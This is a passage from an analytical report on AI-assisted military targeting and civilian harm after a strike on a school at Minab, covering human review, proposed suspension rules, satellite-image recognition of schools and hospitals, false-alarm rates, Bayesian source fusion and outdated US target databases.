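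A numerical threshold can narrow the decision further. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), Dorsey's policy note for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), uses the example of the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher-level approval. No fixed number can settle the legal question of whether the expected harm is excessive, but a busy officer may treat an estimate below the cutoff as the answer. Dorsey worries that AI will produce more of these estimates, faster, and deepen the "illusion of precision warfare".

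Chatham House reports similar concerns about the shrinking space for human judgement. It wants armies to write rules for using the software, partly in their own interest, and to design human-machine teaming so that people and software each do what they are better at. It does not ask armies to give up the software. It treats a system's technical abilities and the rules for its use as separate matters, so improving the technology does not settle how it should be used.

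The case for allowing time to check is stronger than the case for human involvement as such. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two figures digging in a road and suspected a bomb. The crew did not have to fire at once, so they flew round to another angle and saw that the figures were children. They needed a few minutes and the freedom to use them, but no new technology. By contrast, Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* cites reports from Gaza that suggest AI can aggravate unlawful harm. Using AI to speed up parts of the targeting process encourages people to rely on unverified output.

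However, human reviewers also have a poor record. Trusilo and Danks quote a 2022 assessment by Sarah Yager that US air strike teams had misidentified civilians "in case after case after case". Haste was only part of the problem at Minab, since staff had reviewed the building several times over the years without changing its entry. They needed a reason to doubt the entry as well as time to check it.

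### Binding limits and a mandatory halt

Some critics think that guidance and good intentions will not protect human judgement from the pressure for speed. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez (2024) opposes relying on AI to identify, select or engage targets at all, arguing that the technology's faults are permanent and risk adding to civilian suffering. Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, wrote this as a guest on the ICRC's blog. The ICRC itself has made a narrower recommendation, asking armies to review operations afterwards and to retest or suspend an AI system when concerns arise about its reliability, safety or legality.

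Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, proposes turning a recommendation of that kind into law. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would temporarily suspend the system in comparable missions, independent reviewers would examine the data and the approvals, and the government would publicly explain the system's role. Hudson borrows the idea from software engineering, where a team whose service fails too often stops releasing new features until it has understood and fixed the problem. The rule would not treat every civilian death as a crime or ban military AI.

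The existing legal duty to cancel or suspend covers a single attack, while Hudson's rule would cover later strikes that depend on the same software and data. It would take effect before the end of any inquiry, which may take months. It would also shift the burden of proof to commanders, who would have to show that the system was fit to resume.

Suspension would be difficult in practice. Congress would have to decide what counts as grave harm, whose evidence is credible and which missions are comparable. An enemy could invent or exaggerate a massacre to force a halt. Hudson reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so a suspension after Minab might have affected most of the campaign on its first day, when commanders would have resisted it most. If the main fault was in the record, staff working without Maven would still have used the same record. The independent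 review of the data would address that problem better than the suspension.

No such rule is close to adoption. Hudson notes that a House defence bill for the 2027 financial year would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development and recommendations, but would not require an automatic pause. Chatham House considered a binding international framework unlikely in the short term. A narrower rule might have better prospects. It would automatically suspend all targets that rest on records of the same age or from the same source until someone had checked them. This would be easier to defend in wartime because commanders could still strike targets supported by recent intelligence.

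### Records, staffing and procedure

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026), a law professor at the University of Richmond, regards the argument about people and machines as a distraction. Crootof compares Minab with the 2021 Kabul strike and a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. The technology differed, but in each case the military attacked on a mistaken belief, and officials described the attack, or were likely to describe it, with a phrase such as "tragic mistake". Crootof argues that AI can spread bad data faster and make people more confident in it, and that putting a person in the loop does not solve this. In Crootof's view, the Pentagon needs to fix its process for selecting targets.

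The United States began that repair in August 2022, when the Pentagon published a plan to reduce civilian harm. It then hired about 166 people to carry out the plan, which included instructions to use AI tools, so Crootof's position is not opposed to the technology. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a strategy that called for planners to map where civilians were in real time and analyse the risks in depth before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the civilian-harm team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one.

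Several accounts of Minab fit this diagnosis. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the contributing causes that Bloomberg reported from the unreleased review: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Despite the headline, only the last concerns AI, and it is a failing of the people who used it. Yager, now the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, said the findings could not be "boiled down to a blameless mistake". The Yeshiva World reports that even the improved version of Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. It can flag a suspicious entry, but a person with the authority to change it must still do so.

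The best evidence that procedure matters comes from the CNA paper on AI. In the first half of 2005, US forces in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties at checkpoints and around convoys. The numbers fell sharply after commanders ordered new tactics. In Afghanistan, the military began to record every incident, analysts looked for patterns, and headquarters changed its rules on air strikes and checkpoints. Civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year and continued to fall. In January 2011 analysts noticed that the rates were rising again, and they fell after headquarters made further changes.

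Those results compare harm before and after procedures changed, in wars whose intensity also varied, so the new procedures may not explain all of the improvement. They also concern checkpoints and air strikes during an insurgency, not old database entries. Still, harm per operation fell where analysts could measure it, which suggests that a lull in the fighting was not the only cause. New procedures can also increase harm. After a few warning shots hurt civilians, forces in Afghanistan stopped using them and lost one of their few ways to warn approaching drivers. Total harm rose as a result, which analysts discovered only because someone was counting it.

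Staffing alone does not fully explain Minab. An analyst had noted the change at the school in 2019, and the civilian-harm programme existed from 2022 to 2025, yet the official entry remained wrong throughout. A full team at Central Command might have caught the error in the weeks before the war, but no published evidence shows it would have. Staff may also fail to follow existing procedures, as the bypassed alerts suggest. Crootof proposes giving institutions a reason to care, through greater accountability and a way to compensate civilians harmed by accident. Current law often provides neither when nobody intended the harm.

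### Common ground and open questions

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that a person should approve a strike, and that this approval is no safeguard if the person has nothing to check the strike against. Even Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the software, told Albergotti that people could come to rely too much on machine output and cut short "critical human review". Lewis and Ilachinski list out-of-date target data among the risks that AI cannot remove, such as when a warehouse has become a religious centre. Most also accept that software can usefully search for signs of civilian life, although Viveros Álvarez would keep it out of target selection. An army could therefore adopt many of the proposals from each view without contradiction. But its money and time are limited, so it has to decide which safeguard to trust most, and that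 depends on six questions.

- What can sensors show? If images reliably reveal that a depot has become a school, software could recheck every site on a target list. If they mostly show roofs and vehicles, it will pass many schools as military. Pentagon figures from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, had Maven identifying objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, but such figures age quickly.
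- Can anyone keep the records true? Crootof's approach depends on an institution that finds stale entries and corrects them everywhere they appear. If that is impossible for many thousands of sites, a fresh look before each strike becomes more important.
- What do people add? The argument for human judgement is strongest if reviewers know things about local life and law that the data leave out. It is weaker if they sit far away and see only what the software displays.
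- Do people catch the software's errors? Experiments on reviewers bear on this directly. If people usually notice a wrong recommendation, human approval is a second check, and otherwise it mainly adds a signature.
- Does training help? If it does, armies can improve the teams they already have. If its effects are small or fade, they would do better to spend the effort on redesigning the task and the display.
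- Does checking survive speed? Software might free people to spend longer on the doubtful cases, or commanders might use the time it saves to strike more targets. In the second case, even good reviewers with accurate records could run out of time to use them.

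## What images can show about what a building is used for

Software can recheck the buildings on a target list only if their use is visible from above. Researchers have tested this fairly thoroughly for schools and less thoroughly for hospitals. Most of them work on disaster relief or on connecting schools to the internet, and little is public about how well military software performs. Much of what they found should still apply to targeting, because civilian and military software both learn from labelled overhead images and have to tell the same kinds of building apart.

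### How software labels a building

A satellite image is a grid of pixels, and its resolution is the width of ground that each pixel covers. At 60 centimetres, a common resolution for commercial images, a classroom block 30 metres long and 12 metres wide measures 50 pixels by 20. A car is about seven pixels long, and a child is smaller than one pixel. At 10 metres, the best resolution of the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, the same block measures about three pixels by one. Fibaek, Riley and colleagues (2025) tried Sentinel-2 images as one stage of a system for finding schools across Africa, then dropped them because they barely improved the results (*A Multi-tiered Human-in-the-loop Approach for Interactive School Mapping*).

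The software works on small tiles cut from the larger image. In *Large-scale School Mapping using Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for Universal School Connectivity*, Tingzon, Ozturk and Dotu (2024) used tiles 300 metres on each side at 60-centimetre resolution. They shrank each tile to 224 by 224 pixels, so each pixel the software analysed covered about 1.3 metres.

A neural network learns from tiles already labelled "school" or "not a school", for example. During training it produces a label for each tile, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the errors. The labels usually come from government registers or public maps, which contain mistakes. Elmimouni, Fourati and Alouini (2026), in *Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning*, started with 12,000 recorded school locations in the United States. Some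 of the points lay in the sea, in a forest or on a nearby road. An automatic filter removed the worst of these, and a second program outlined the buildings near each remaining point, which left 8,703 usable images. The researchers trained a detector on these roughly labelled images and then corrected it with images they had labelled by hand, in some trials as few as 50.

The network learns whatever visual cues separate the labelled groups. For schools these include playgrounds, running tracks, basketball courts, open fields and clusters of similar buildings. Heat maps can show which pixels most influenced a label, and Fibaek and colleagues noticed that such maps often highlighted the playground rather than the school building. These cues are sensible but can mislead, because some schools have only a bare yard and many barracks have a sports pitch.

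The software gives each image tile a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the user chooses the cut-off above which a tile counts as a school. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90 per cent chance that the tile shows a school only if someone has checked the scores against real cases. Tingzon and colleagues set their cut-offs low, between about 0.32 and 0.40, because a reviewer can delete a false school more easily than find one that the software missed. An army that wanted to find protected sites on its target list would have the same reason to set the cut-off low.

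### Why use is harder to see than form

Software can recognise some military objects well because their function determines their shape. Lewis and Ilachinski mention Chinese research that reported 92 per cent accuracy in identifying US military aircraft on runways. An aircraft needs wings, and a runway has to be long and straight. A school, a barracks and an office need only rooms, corridors and a roof, so any of the three could occupy the same rectangular block.

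Christie, Fendley and colleagues note in *Functional Map of the World* (2017) that most buildings are designed to be recognised from the ground, and that it may be impossible to tell what a building is for from a single overhead image. Owners also convert buildings to new uses, and the outside may not change until years later, if at all.

The best evidence of a building's use is often the activity around it, but whether an image shows that activity depends on when the satellite passes. Christie and colleagues suggest that a car park full during business hours could distinguish an office from a block of flats. For a school, the equivalent sign is a yard full of children, which an image taken in the evening or during the holidays will not show.

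The legal test also covers a building's purpose, meaning its intended future use, which a camera cannot record. Soldiers may also store ammunition in a classroom without leaving any trace on the roof or in the yard. A clear picture of a school is therefore strong evidence that the building is a school, but weaker evidence that it is still protected. If a picture shows no sign of a school, that is only weak evidence that the building isn't one, since many schools look like ordinary buildings.

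### Scores for hospitals and schools

Christie and colleagues assembled over a million satellite images from more than 200 countries and territories, with support from a research agency of the US intelligence services. They gave software an image with a box around one site, and the software had to classify the site as one of 62 kinds of place or reject the box as a false detection. For most sites, the software had several images taken on different dates.

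Each category has an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For hospitals, precision is the share of the software's "hospital" labels that are right, and recall is the share of real hospitals that it labels as hospitals. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. The table gives F1 for three versions of the software, one of which received no images, only metadata such as the location, the date, the camera angle and the size of the box.

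| Category | Metadata only | Images only | Image sequence and metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Educational institution | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Military facility | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Police station | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Office building | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Runway | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Wind farm | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.46 would mean that the software missed more than half of the hospitals. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2017, so the absolute numbers are out of date. The order of the categories has probably changed less, because runways and wind farms have a distinctive form, unlike hospitals and offices.

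The metadata column shows that the software scored 0.43 for military facilities without using the images, presumably because bases tend to be large and to lie in particular places. A school in one corner of a former base has the location of a base, and if an analyst draws the box around the whole compound, the box is also the size of a base. Software that relied on location and size would tend to keep classifying the site as military.

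Schools have received far more attention since then because of Giga, a project of UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union that aims to connect every school to the internet by 2030. Giga first has to find the schools, and some countries don't know where many of theirs are. Kenya has coordinates for only about 7,000 of its roughly 33,000. Tingzon and colleagues, who work for UNICEF, trained models for ten African countries on registered schools and on twice as many other places, including hospitals, churches, hotels and offices. Their images came from the satellite company Maxar through a US government licence.

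The models' recall in identifying schools ranged from 92 per cent in Namibia to 99.7 per cent in Senegal, and their precision from 87 per cent in Malawi to 97 per cent in Kenya. In several countries they did slightly worse in towns, probably because hospitals, mosques and government buildings there resemble schools.

Those scores, however, come from a test on filtered images. The researchers had removed any image of a known school in which the school was missing or could not be distinguished from the buildings around it. Elmimouni and colleagues likewise kept only visually unambiguous schools in their hand-labelled American images. This filtering is reasonable for training a good detector, but it excludes the buildings on which a targeting team most needs help, such as a school that still looks like part of a base.

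A comparison with Senegal's own school register gives a rougher and more realistic picture. Tingzon and colleagues ran their model over the whole country with a cut-off of 0.5, and it predicted 12,352 schools, against 9,033 on the register. Only 6,983 matched, about 77 per cent of the registered schools. Of the other 2,050 registered schools, some had wrong coordinates and the model missed others. The remaining 5,369 predictions matched nothing on the register. They could have been unrecorded schools or false alarms, and government staff still had to check them.

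Fibaek and colleagues, at the European Space Agency and Giga, trained one model for the whole of Africa and reported 83.2 per cent accuracy in telling tiles with schools from tiles without. Their non-school examples included military sites, but they gave no separate score for these. One-fifth of the non-school points were in uninhabited areas, which are easy to rule out. At an earlier stage they used only population, night-time lights, type of settlement and similar data, with no picture of the building, and still reached 92 per cent precision and 88 per cent recall. Data on where people live are a good guide to where schools are, but they do not help identify which building in a town is the school.

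Vision-language models take a picture and a written question and answer in words. They could in principle explain why a building looks like a clinic, which makes them attractive for checking targets. *DisasterInsight* (Tehrani, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant test of them, uses satellite images from before and after floods, fires and earthquakes. It adds building uses from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain, and tests five models on sorting buildings into eight types, including medical and educational.

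Before training on the task, the five models named the right type for 75 to 91 per cent of buildings. Most of the buildings were homes, so accuracy is a poor guide here too. Macro-F1 corrects for the imbalance by averaging the F1 scores of all eight types with equal weight. A model that called everything residential could score at most 12.5 per cent, and the five models scored between 21 and 30 per cent. After training, the best model reached 93 per cent accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 37 per cent, and a second reached the same accuracy while its macro-F1 stayed at 24 per cent. The models did badly on rare types such as medical buildings, which they often confused with more common ones.

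The labels in this test are imperfect too. Only about 14 per cent of the buildings had a usable entry on the map, and the map may record how a building was used after the image was taken. The test used openly available models, and the leading commercial systems of late 2026 may do better. Still, after training, the same models judged damage correctly about 90 per cent of the time, so they could interpret the images but had difficulty identifying what the buildings were used for.

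Other tests of general models gave similar results. In *RSVLM-QA* (2025), the best of six models answered about 67 per cent of questions about satellite images correctly, and all six were weakest at counting. *Built Environment Reasoning from Remote Sensing Imagery Using Large Vision--Language Models* (2026) also found that general models struggled until researchers trained them on a small amount of relevant data. General models can also miss military sites. For *SAMChat* (2025), researchers collected images of surface-to-air missile sites and had an expert in military imagery check them. A general model's descriptions of some confirmed sites mentioned nothing military. An army therefore could not safely assume that a place is civilian because such a model reports nothing military there.

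### Countries missing from the training data

Wars often take place in countries that appear in few training images. Christie and colleagues had 18,750 image sequences from the United States, but only 540 from Iran, 112 from Somalia, 35 from Afghanistan and 19 from the Palestinian territories. They had more from Syria and Iraq, with over 1,100 each.

The clearest measurement of how poorly a detector can perform outside the country where it was trained comes from Lesotho. Elmimouni, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *Signal from Space*, took a school detector trained in the United States and ran it unchanged on images from Lesotho. Its precision was 30 per cent and its recall 47 per cent, so most of its alerts were wrong and it missed more than half of the schools. After further training on 200 local images, its precision rose to 84 per cent and its recall to 95 per cent. A detector trained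 only on the local images reached 88 per cent on both. The size of the improvement is hard to dispute, but the figures are approximate because the test set had only 129 images, all hand-picked, and a detection counted only if the software placed its box accurately.

Labelling two hundred images takes little work, and armed forces could do it long before a war. Reliable labels are harder to get for buildings in a hostile country, where nobody can visit the sites. Public maps and school websites would supply many of them, but if no map shows that an old barracks has become a school, that change would be missing from the training data as well as from the target record.

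A model trained on images from a nearby country can sometimes be used when local training images are lacking. Tingzon and colleagues found that models generally transferred well between nearby countries, such as Benin and Ghana, but that models trained on few schools, such as Botswana's, transferred poorly. Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, tested transfer among 25 countries with images from *Functional Map of the World*. Across their datasets, comparing places by features learned from geotagged photographs predicted how much accuracy a model would lose better than geographic distance did, which was a poor guide. The comparison needs only coordinates, so an army could estimate where its software is likely to fail before it has any labelled images from the country.

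How well software recognises a building's use depends on when the image was taken as well as where. *WILDS* (2020) used the same collection to test how well software copes with new years and regions, scoring it on the region where it does worst. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a split in which images from 2002 to 2013 represent familiar conditions and images from 2016 to 2018 represent unfamiliar ones. The software generally did worst on Africa. The number of training images does not fully explain this, because Oceania had even fewer.

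Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes requiring commanders to certify, before their forces use a targeting system in a new region, that someone has validated it for local civilian conditions and for the aid organisations working there. The results from Lesotho support this rule, because they suggest that a certificate based on American images would provide very little assurance.

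### Comparing images over time

Change detection software can detect that a place has altered without identifying what the place is. The software aligns two images so that each pixel covers the same patch of ground in both. It then corrects for differences in light and season, compares the pixels or the patterns around them, and marks any area where the difference exceeds a cut-off. A person or a second program has to interpret the change.

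The images of a site in *Functional Map of the World* do not line up exactly, so Christie and colleagues could not simply compare them pixel by pixel. A tall building appears to lean a different way when the satellite's viewing angle changes, and shadows move with the hour and the season. Software that flags every such difference produces many false alarms, but raising the threshold for flagging a change can make it miss a new gate.

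Comparing an older picture of a site with a newer one is a good way to find new walls, entrances, buildings and sports courts, the kinds of change that appeared at the Minab school. It cannot find changes made entirely indoors or before the older picture was taken. The most useful older picture is therefore one from the date when analysts last confirmed the target record, because if the site has changed since then, the evidence behind the record no longer describes it. The comparison needs no label such as "school", and an alert would be a reason to hold the target back until somebody had looked at it.

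Few scores have been published for detecting changes in a building's use from images. In the *DisasterInsight* test, models asked what had changed between two images were right 23 to 62 per cent of the time before special training and about 90 per cent afterwards. Their macro-F1 after training was only about 53, so they again did much worse on the rarer answers. Floods, fires and storms had also caused the changes, and such damage is usually far easier to see than a barracks becoming a school. Fibaek and colleagues describe their school map as static and leave tracking openings and closures to future work.

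Several images of a site can also help software identify it, even when the software is not looking for changes. In Christie and colleagues' tests, the average F1 score rose from 0.62 with one image to 0.68 when the software combined all the images of a site. A second image may show a full car park, or a yard that trees had hidden in the first.

### Cloud, smoke, angle and darkness

Christie and colleagues discarded about 30 per cent of their candidate images because of cloud. A satellite may take days to return to a place, and Christie and colleagues note that months can pass before it gets an unobstructed view. Because buildings don't move, planners can usually wait for a clear day or send an aircraft, though smoke from earlier strikes may cover the area once a campaign has begun.

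The viewing angle determines which parts of a site are visible. A camera pointing straight down shows courtyards and roof markings but hardly any of the walls. Christie and colleagues found that people checking images rejected many genuine American wind farms, probably because tall, thin towers are almost invisible from directly above. A slanted view shows doors, windows and painted walls, but a tall building can hide the playground behind it.

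Radar satellites send out their own radio signal, so they can work through cloud and at night. Their images record how surfaces reflect radio waves, so they show metal and hard edges well but do not show paint. In some tests, Tehrani and colleagues gave their models radar images alongside ordinary ones, and concluded that radar alone did not close the gap in understanding buildings.

Thermal cameras, which many drones carry, measure differences in temperature. Loye (1997) explains in *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras* that they work at night and through smoke, foliage and light rain, but do not distinguish colours. A thermal image can therefore show warm engines and people in a yard, but not that the cross on the roof is red.

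### How visible the red cross and red crescent are from the air

A hospital's roof may not show what the building is used for, so the Geneva Conventions' provision for hospitals to display a red cross, red crescent or red crystal can help identify it. The emblem helps only if the attacker can see it. *Hiding the emblem* describes how Marcel Junod, an ICRC delegate, tested the markings from an Ethiopian Red Cross aircraft as early as 1936, during the Italian invasion of Ethiopia. A flag nine metres across was visible from 2,200 metres, but emblems of one metre and of 60 centimetres disappeared at 200 metres.

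The same problem exists in digital images. At 60 centimetres per pixel, Junod's large flag would be 15 pixels wide, enough for software to find a cross. The one-metre emblem would be less than two pixels wide, and no training could enable software to recover its shape. An ICRC article, *Visibility of the distinctive emblem on medical establishments, units, and transports*, concluded decades later that the findings of the 1936 tests still held, although aerial observation equipment had improved.

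Meanwhile, the range of weapons has increased. Eberlin, an adviser to the ICRC, wrote in *The identification of medical aircraft in periods of armed conflict* (1982) that the emblem on a medical aircraft was often visible only from much less than 1,000 metres, while homing missiles could strike from beyond that range. The crew firing the missile may therefore never be close enough to see the emblem.

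Loye reports trials of a remedy for thermal cameras. The Swiss army flew over emblems between two and ten metres across, made with special tape that contrasts with its surroundings in a thermal image. The emblems could be seen by day and by night, but size was decisive and dew made them fainter. (The ICRC is also developing a digital emblem, which D'Cunha and Vignati (2026), in *IHLs lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, describe as a marker for protected services in cyber operations.)

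An article in Just Security argues that targeting software is not tested on protected emblems. According to the article, the US Defense Department does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers, and the department's developers train systems mainly on signs of threat. The article proposes pass/fail tests in which software must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present, and a working group led by the ICRC to set standards for training data.

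This argument is well supported on the missing requirement, but its claim about training is an inference. Just Security partly concedes this by writing that emblems "appear" to be absent from the data, much of which is secret. The article also acknowledges that fighters may misuse emblems. A system that blocked a recommendation whenever it detected an emblem would reward that misuse, whereas alerting a person, as Lewis and Ilachinski propose, would let someone investigate.

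Aid organisations are harder to recognise than hospitals because they use many different logos and may also look military. They travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, work from guarded compounds and talk regularly to armed groups. Software trained to recognise threats could treat each of these habits as a sign of one.

A test on emblems would take few resources and is worth requiring, but it would help only sites with a large, clean marking that the sensor can resolve. The red cross and red crescent mark medical services, so they would not help to protect a school. Image recognition could play a more modest part in the reporting system that Trusilo and Danks propose, by helping to confirm hospitals that follow the marking standards. A missing emblem would then be a reason to ask the hospital about it.

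### False alarms when protected sites are rare

Even a good checker will mostly raise false alarms if few of the proposed targets are protected. Suppose a list of 1,000 proposed targets contains 10 schools or hospitals and 990 military sites. If the checker catches 90 per cent of the protected sites and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, it will flag 9 protected sites and about 50 military ones. Only about 15 per cent of its alerts will be right.

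Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would leave about 10 false alarms, and nearly half of the alerts would then be correct. Raising the catch rate from 90 per cent to 100 per cent would barely change the share of correct alerts, though it would detect the one site in ten that is now missed.

Published precision figures can mislead for the same reason. In Tingzon and colleagues' tests, one tile in three contained a school. Their scores for Senegal imply that the model wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the tiles without a school. If only one tile in a hundred contained a school, the same model's precision would fall from 94 per cent to about 24 per cent.

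A checker can be valuable even if most of its alerts are wrong. In the invented example, it reduces the number of sites that need a close look from 1,000 to 59, and a staff with a few days could obtain fresh images of all 59. However, the staff may not keep taking the alerts seriously. The greater danger is the missed site, which is now among the 941 targets that the software has apparently cleared. If the checker misses sites for a systematic reason, such as poor performance on converted barracks, running it again will not find them.

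### A test that would settle the question

None of these studies measures performance on protected sites in buildings that look military or once were. Such a test would start with several hundred buildings whose use on a known date had been confirmed on the ground. These would include schools and clinics in former barracks, ordinary schools and hospitals, working military sites, and offices that resemble them. Most would be in countries that had supplied no training images. The testers would provide the images that planners would have had, with the same age, cloud cover and viewing angle, and would withhold place names and coordinates so that the software could not look up the answer.

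Experienced image analysts and the software would label the same sites from the same pictures. Both could answer "cannot tell", and the testers would count how often they did. A second round would add an older image of each site, to measure the contribution of change detection. The testers would report results separately for each kind of building and calculate false alarms for a list on which protected sites are as rare as in practice.

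The number of converted buildings tested matters most. If the software missed none of 30, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. If it missed none of 300, we could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about 1 per cent.

If software found almost all the converted schools with few false alarms, armed forces could run it over every target list and suspend the flagged sites until someone had checked them. If it recognised ordinary schools but missed converted ones, it could confirm planners' suspicion that a site was a school, but could not show that an old record was still correct. If the analysts also failed on the same pictures, the pictures probably do not show what the buildings are used for, and armed forces would need other sources.

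## Combining sources and keeping target records current

When a picture does not show what a building is for, analysts turn to intercepted signals, informants, maps and the existing target record. Combining these sources is called data fusion. People or software first decide which reports concern the same building, then weigh the evidence in them. The misassociation that Lewis and Ilachinski describe is an error in matching reports to buildings, while an error in weighing the evidence can make weak evidence look strong.

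### Why agreement among sources can mislead

Suppose a building is as likely to be military as civilian, so the odds are 1 to 1. An analyst then receives a report that is nine times as likely to turn up for a military building as for a civilian one. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability from new evidence, the analyst multiplies the odds by nine. Two more reports of the same strength bring the odds to 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, so the chance that the building is civilian drops to 1 in 730.

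Multiplying the odds from the three reports is valid only if the reports are independent, so that an error in one does not make an error in the others more likely. If the writers of all three copied the same old database entry, the second and third reports add no information. The odds are still 9 to 1, which leaves a 1 in 10 chance that the building is civilian. On a list of 1,000 such buildings, about 100 would be civilian, but planners who assumed the reports were independent would expect only one or two.

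Even a slight suspicion of copying should remove most of the apparent certainty. Suppose each report has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and there is a 10 per cent chance that all three come from one source. For a military building, the chance that all three reports call it military is 0.9 × 0.729 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.746. For a civilian building, it is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.011. The odds are then about 68 to 1, less than a tenth of the odds if the analyst assumed the reports were independent.

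Double-counted evidence can also outweigh strong evidence that a building is protected. A recent photograph might favour "school" by 50 to 1. If double counting has inflated the odds that the building is military to 729 to 1, those odds are still about 15 to 1 after the photograph is taken into account, and an officer might well approve the target. Starting from the true odds of 9 to 1, the same photograph would put the odds at more than 5 to 1 that the building is a school.

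Reports can depend on each other without any copying. Two analysts who study the same seven-year-old image will probably make the same mistake, and an analyst who has just read that a compound is a naval base may mistake its playground for a parade ground. To count each original observation only once, fusion software would need a record of the observations behind each report and their dates. Agencies often conceal their sources from one another, however, so this record may be missing.

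### How records go out of date

An entry that was correct when written becomes wrong if the site changes. If, to take an invented rate, 2 per cent of sites change use each year, the share of entries still correct after *n* years is 0.98ⁿ. The pattern would be similar for any steady rate.

| Years since the last real check | Share of entries now wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 7 | 13% |
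| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |

At this rate, an entry that was certainly right seven years ago now supports "military" by between 6 and 7 to 1. Later reports that only repeat the entry do not raise those odds, however many there are.

Most changes would not turn a military site into a protected one. A navy depot, for example, might become an army depot or a warehouse. If one change in ten did, a list of 1,000 seven-year-old entries would contain about 13 schools, clinics or other protected sites. War probably speeds up these changes, because hospitals move and displaced families shelter in empty public buildings.

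The internal US rule that analysts revalidate developed targets every three to five years would reduce errors in the target list but not eliminate them. If staff rechecked every entry exactly every five years, about 5 per cent of the list would still be wrong on any given day. Practice may also fall short of the rule. A former senior defence official quoted in RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that once a target is in the database, people might not look at it again until commanders consider striking it.

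### The US target database and its delayed successor

The Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, dates from the 1980s and is still the official source for US target records. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, reported in *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that people had to update most entries by hand and that the database could not hold all the information forces needed. It also fed hundreds of other intelligence, planning and operations systems, so one wrong entry could appear in many of them.

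A correction may fail to reach MIDB for technical reasons. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that at least two databases in which analysts comment on images had never been connected to MIDB. In 2019, an analyst entered a note about the Minab school in a tool of this kind.

Analysts may also lack the authority to correct a record. GAO found that only certain organisations could create or change MIDB records, each in its own field. It classed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose analysts study satellite images, as a contributor of source material, not a producer of records. This restriction protects the database against careless edits, but an analyst who spots a new playground may have to persuade a colleague in another agency to change the entry.

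In 2018, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began developing the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS) to replace MIDB. The agency intended MARS to bring in data automatically, detect anomalies and include publicly available information, which MIDB does not contain. Such information would have been useful for a school with its own website.

The DIA wanted to let anyone in defence intelligence add or update records, but GAO warned that it was unclear how the agency would check the changes in time. Open editing might have let the analyst's note through, but it would also let through errors. GAO also warned that the technology for automatic updating was immature and that analysts would need to understand how it reached its results. The military's Joint Staff estimated that modernising just three targeting systems to use everything in MARS would cost $155 million.

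The Government Accountability Office (GAO) made only one recommendation, that the Defense Intelligence Agency draw up a plan for consulting the system's users. GAO did not ask anyone to measure how many target records were wrong. The agency drew up the plan in June 2021, and GAO closed the recommendation.

The schedule then slipped. ExecutiveGov (2023) reported that the agency's director expected full operation in 2025. By autumn 2024 the project was about a year late, according to Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024). Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* gave a target of early 2026, when the agency would retire MIDB. In June 2026, four months after the school strike, Manson still described the replacement as a plan.

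Staff have updated records in bursts, usually when a war seems close. Manson's sources said that in the mid-2010s some target data for Syria, then a low priority, were 10 to 20 years out of date, and that staff worked double shifts and weekends to update them by hand. Starting in 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, the intelligence agencies spent more than a year updating several thousand old targets there. Iran's navy was also a low priority for the DIA, according to The New York Times. The oldest records therefore tend to describe places that nobody expected to attack, and if war comes suddenly, staff need them all at once, when they have the least time to check them.

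No-strike lists need the same upkeep. A former Pentagon worker told TribLIVE that updates to the lists stopped after Hegseth cut the office responsible. A Central Command spokesman denied reports that the command had only one person assigned to work on civilian harm, but gave no other figure.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine. The unpublished document, which Bloomberg has seen, tells forces to share standardised target intelligence rather than rely on local databases. It also acknowledges that no single system for doing this has emerged.

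### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

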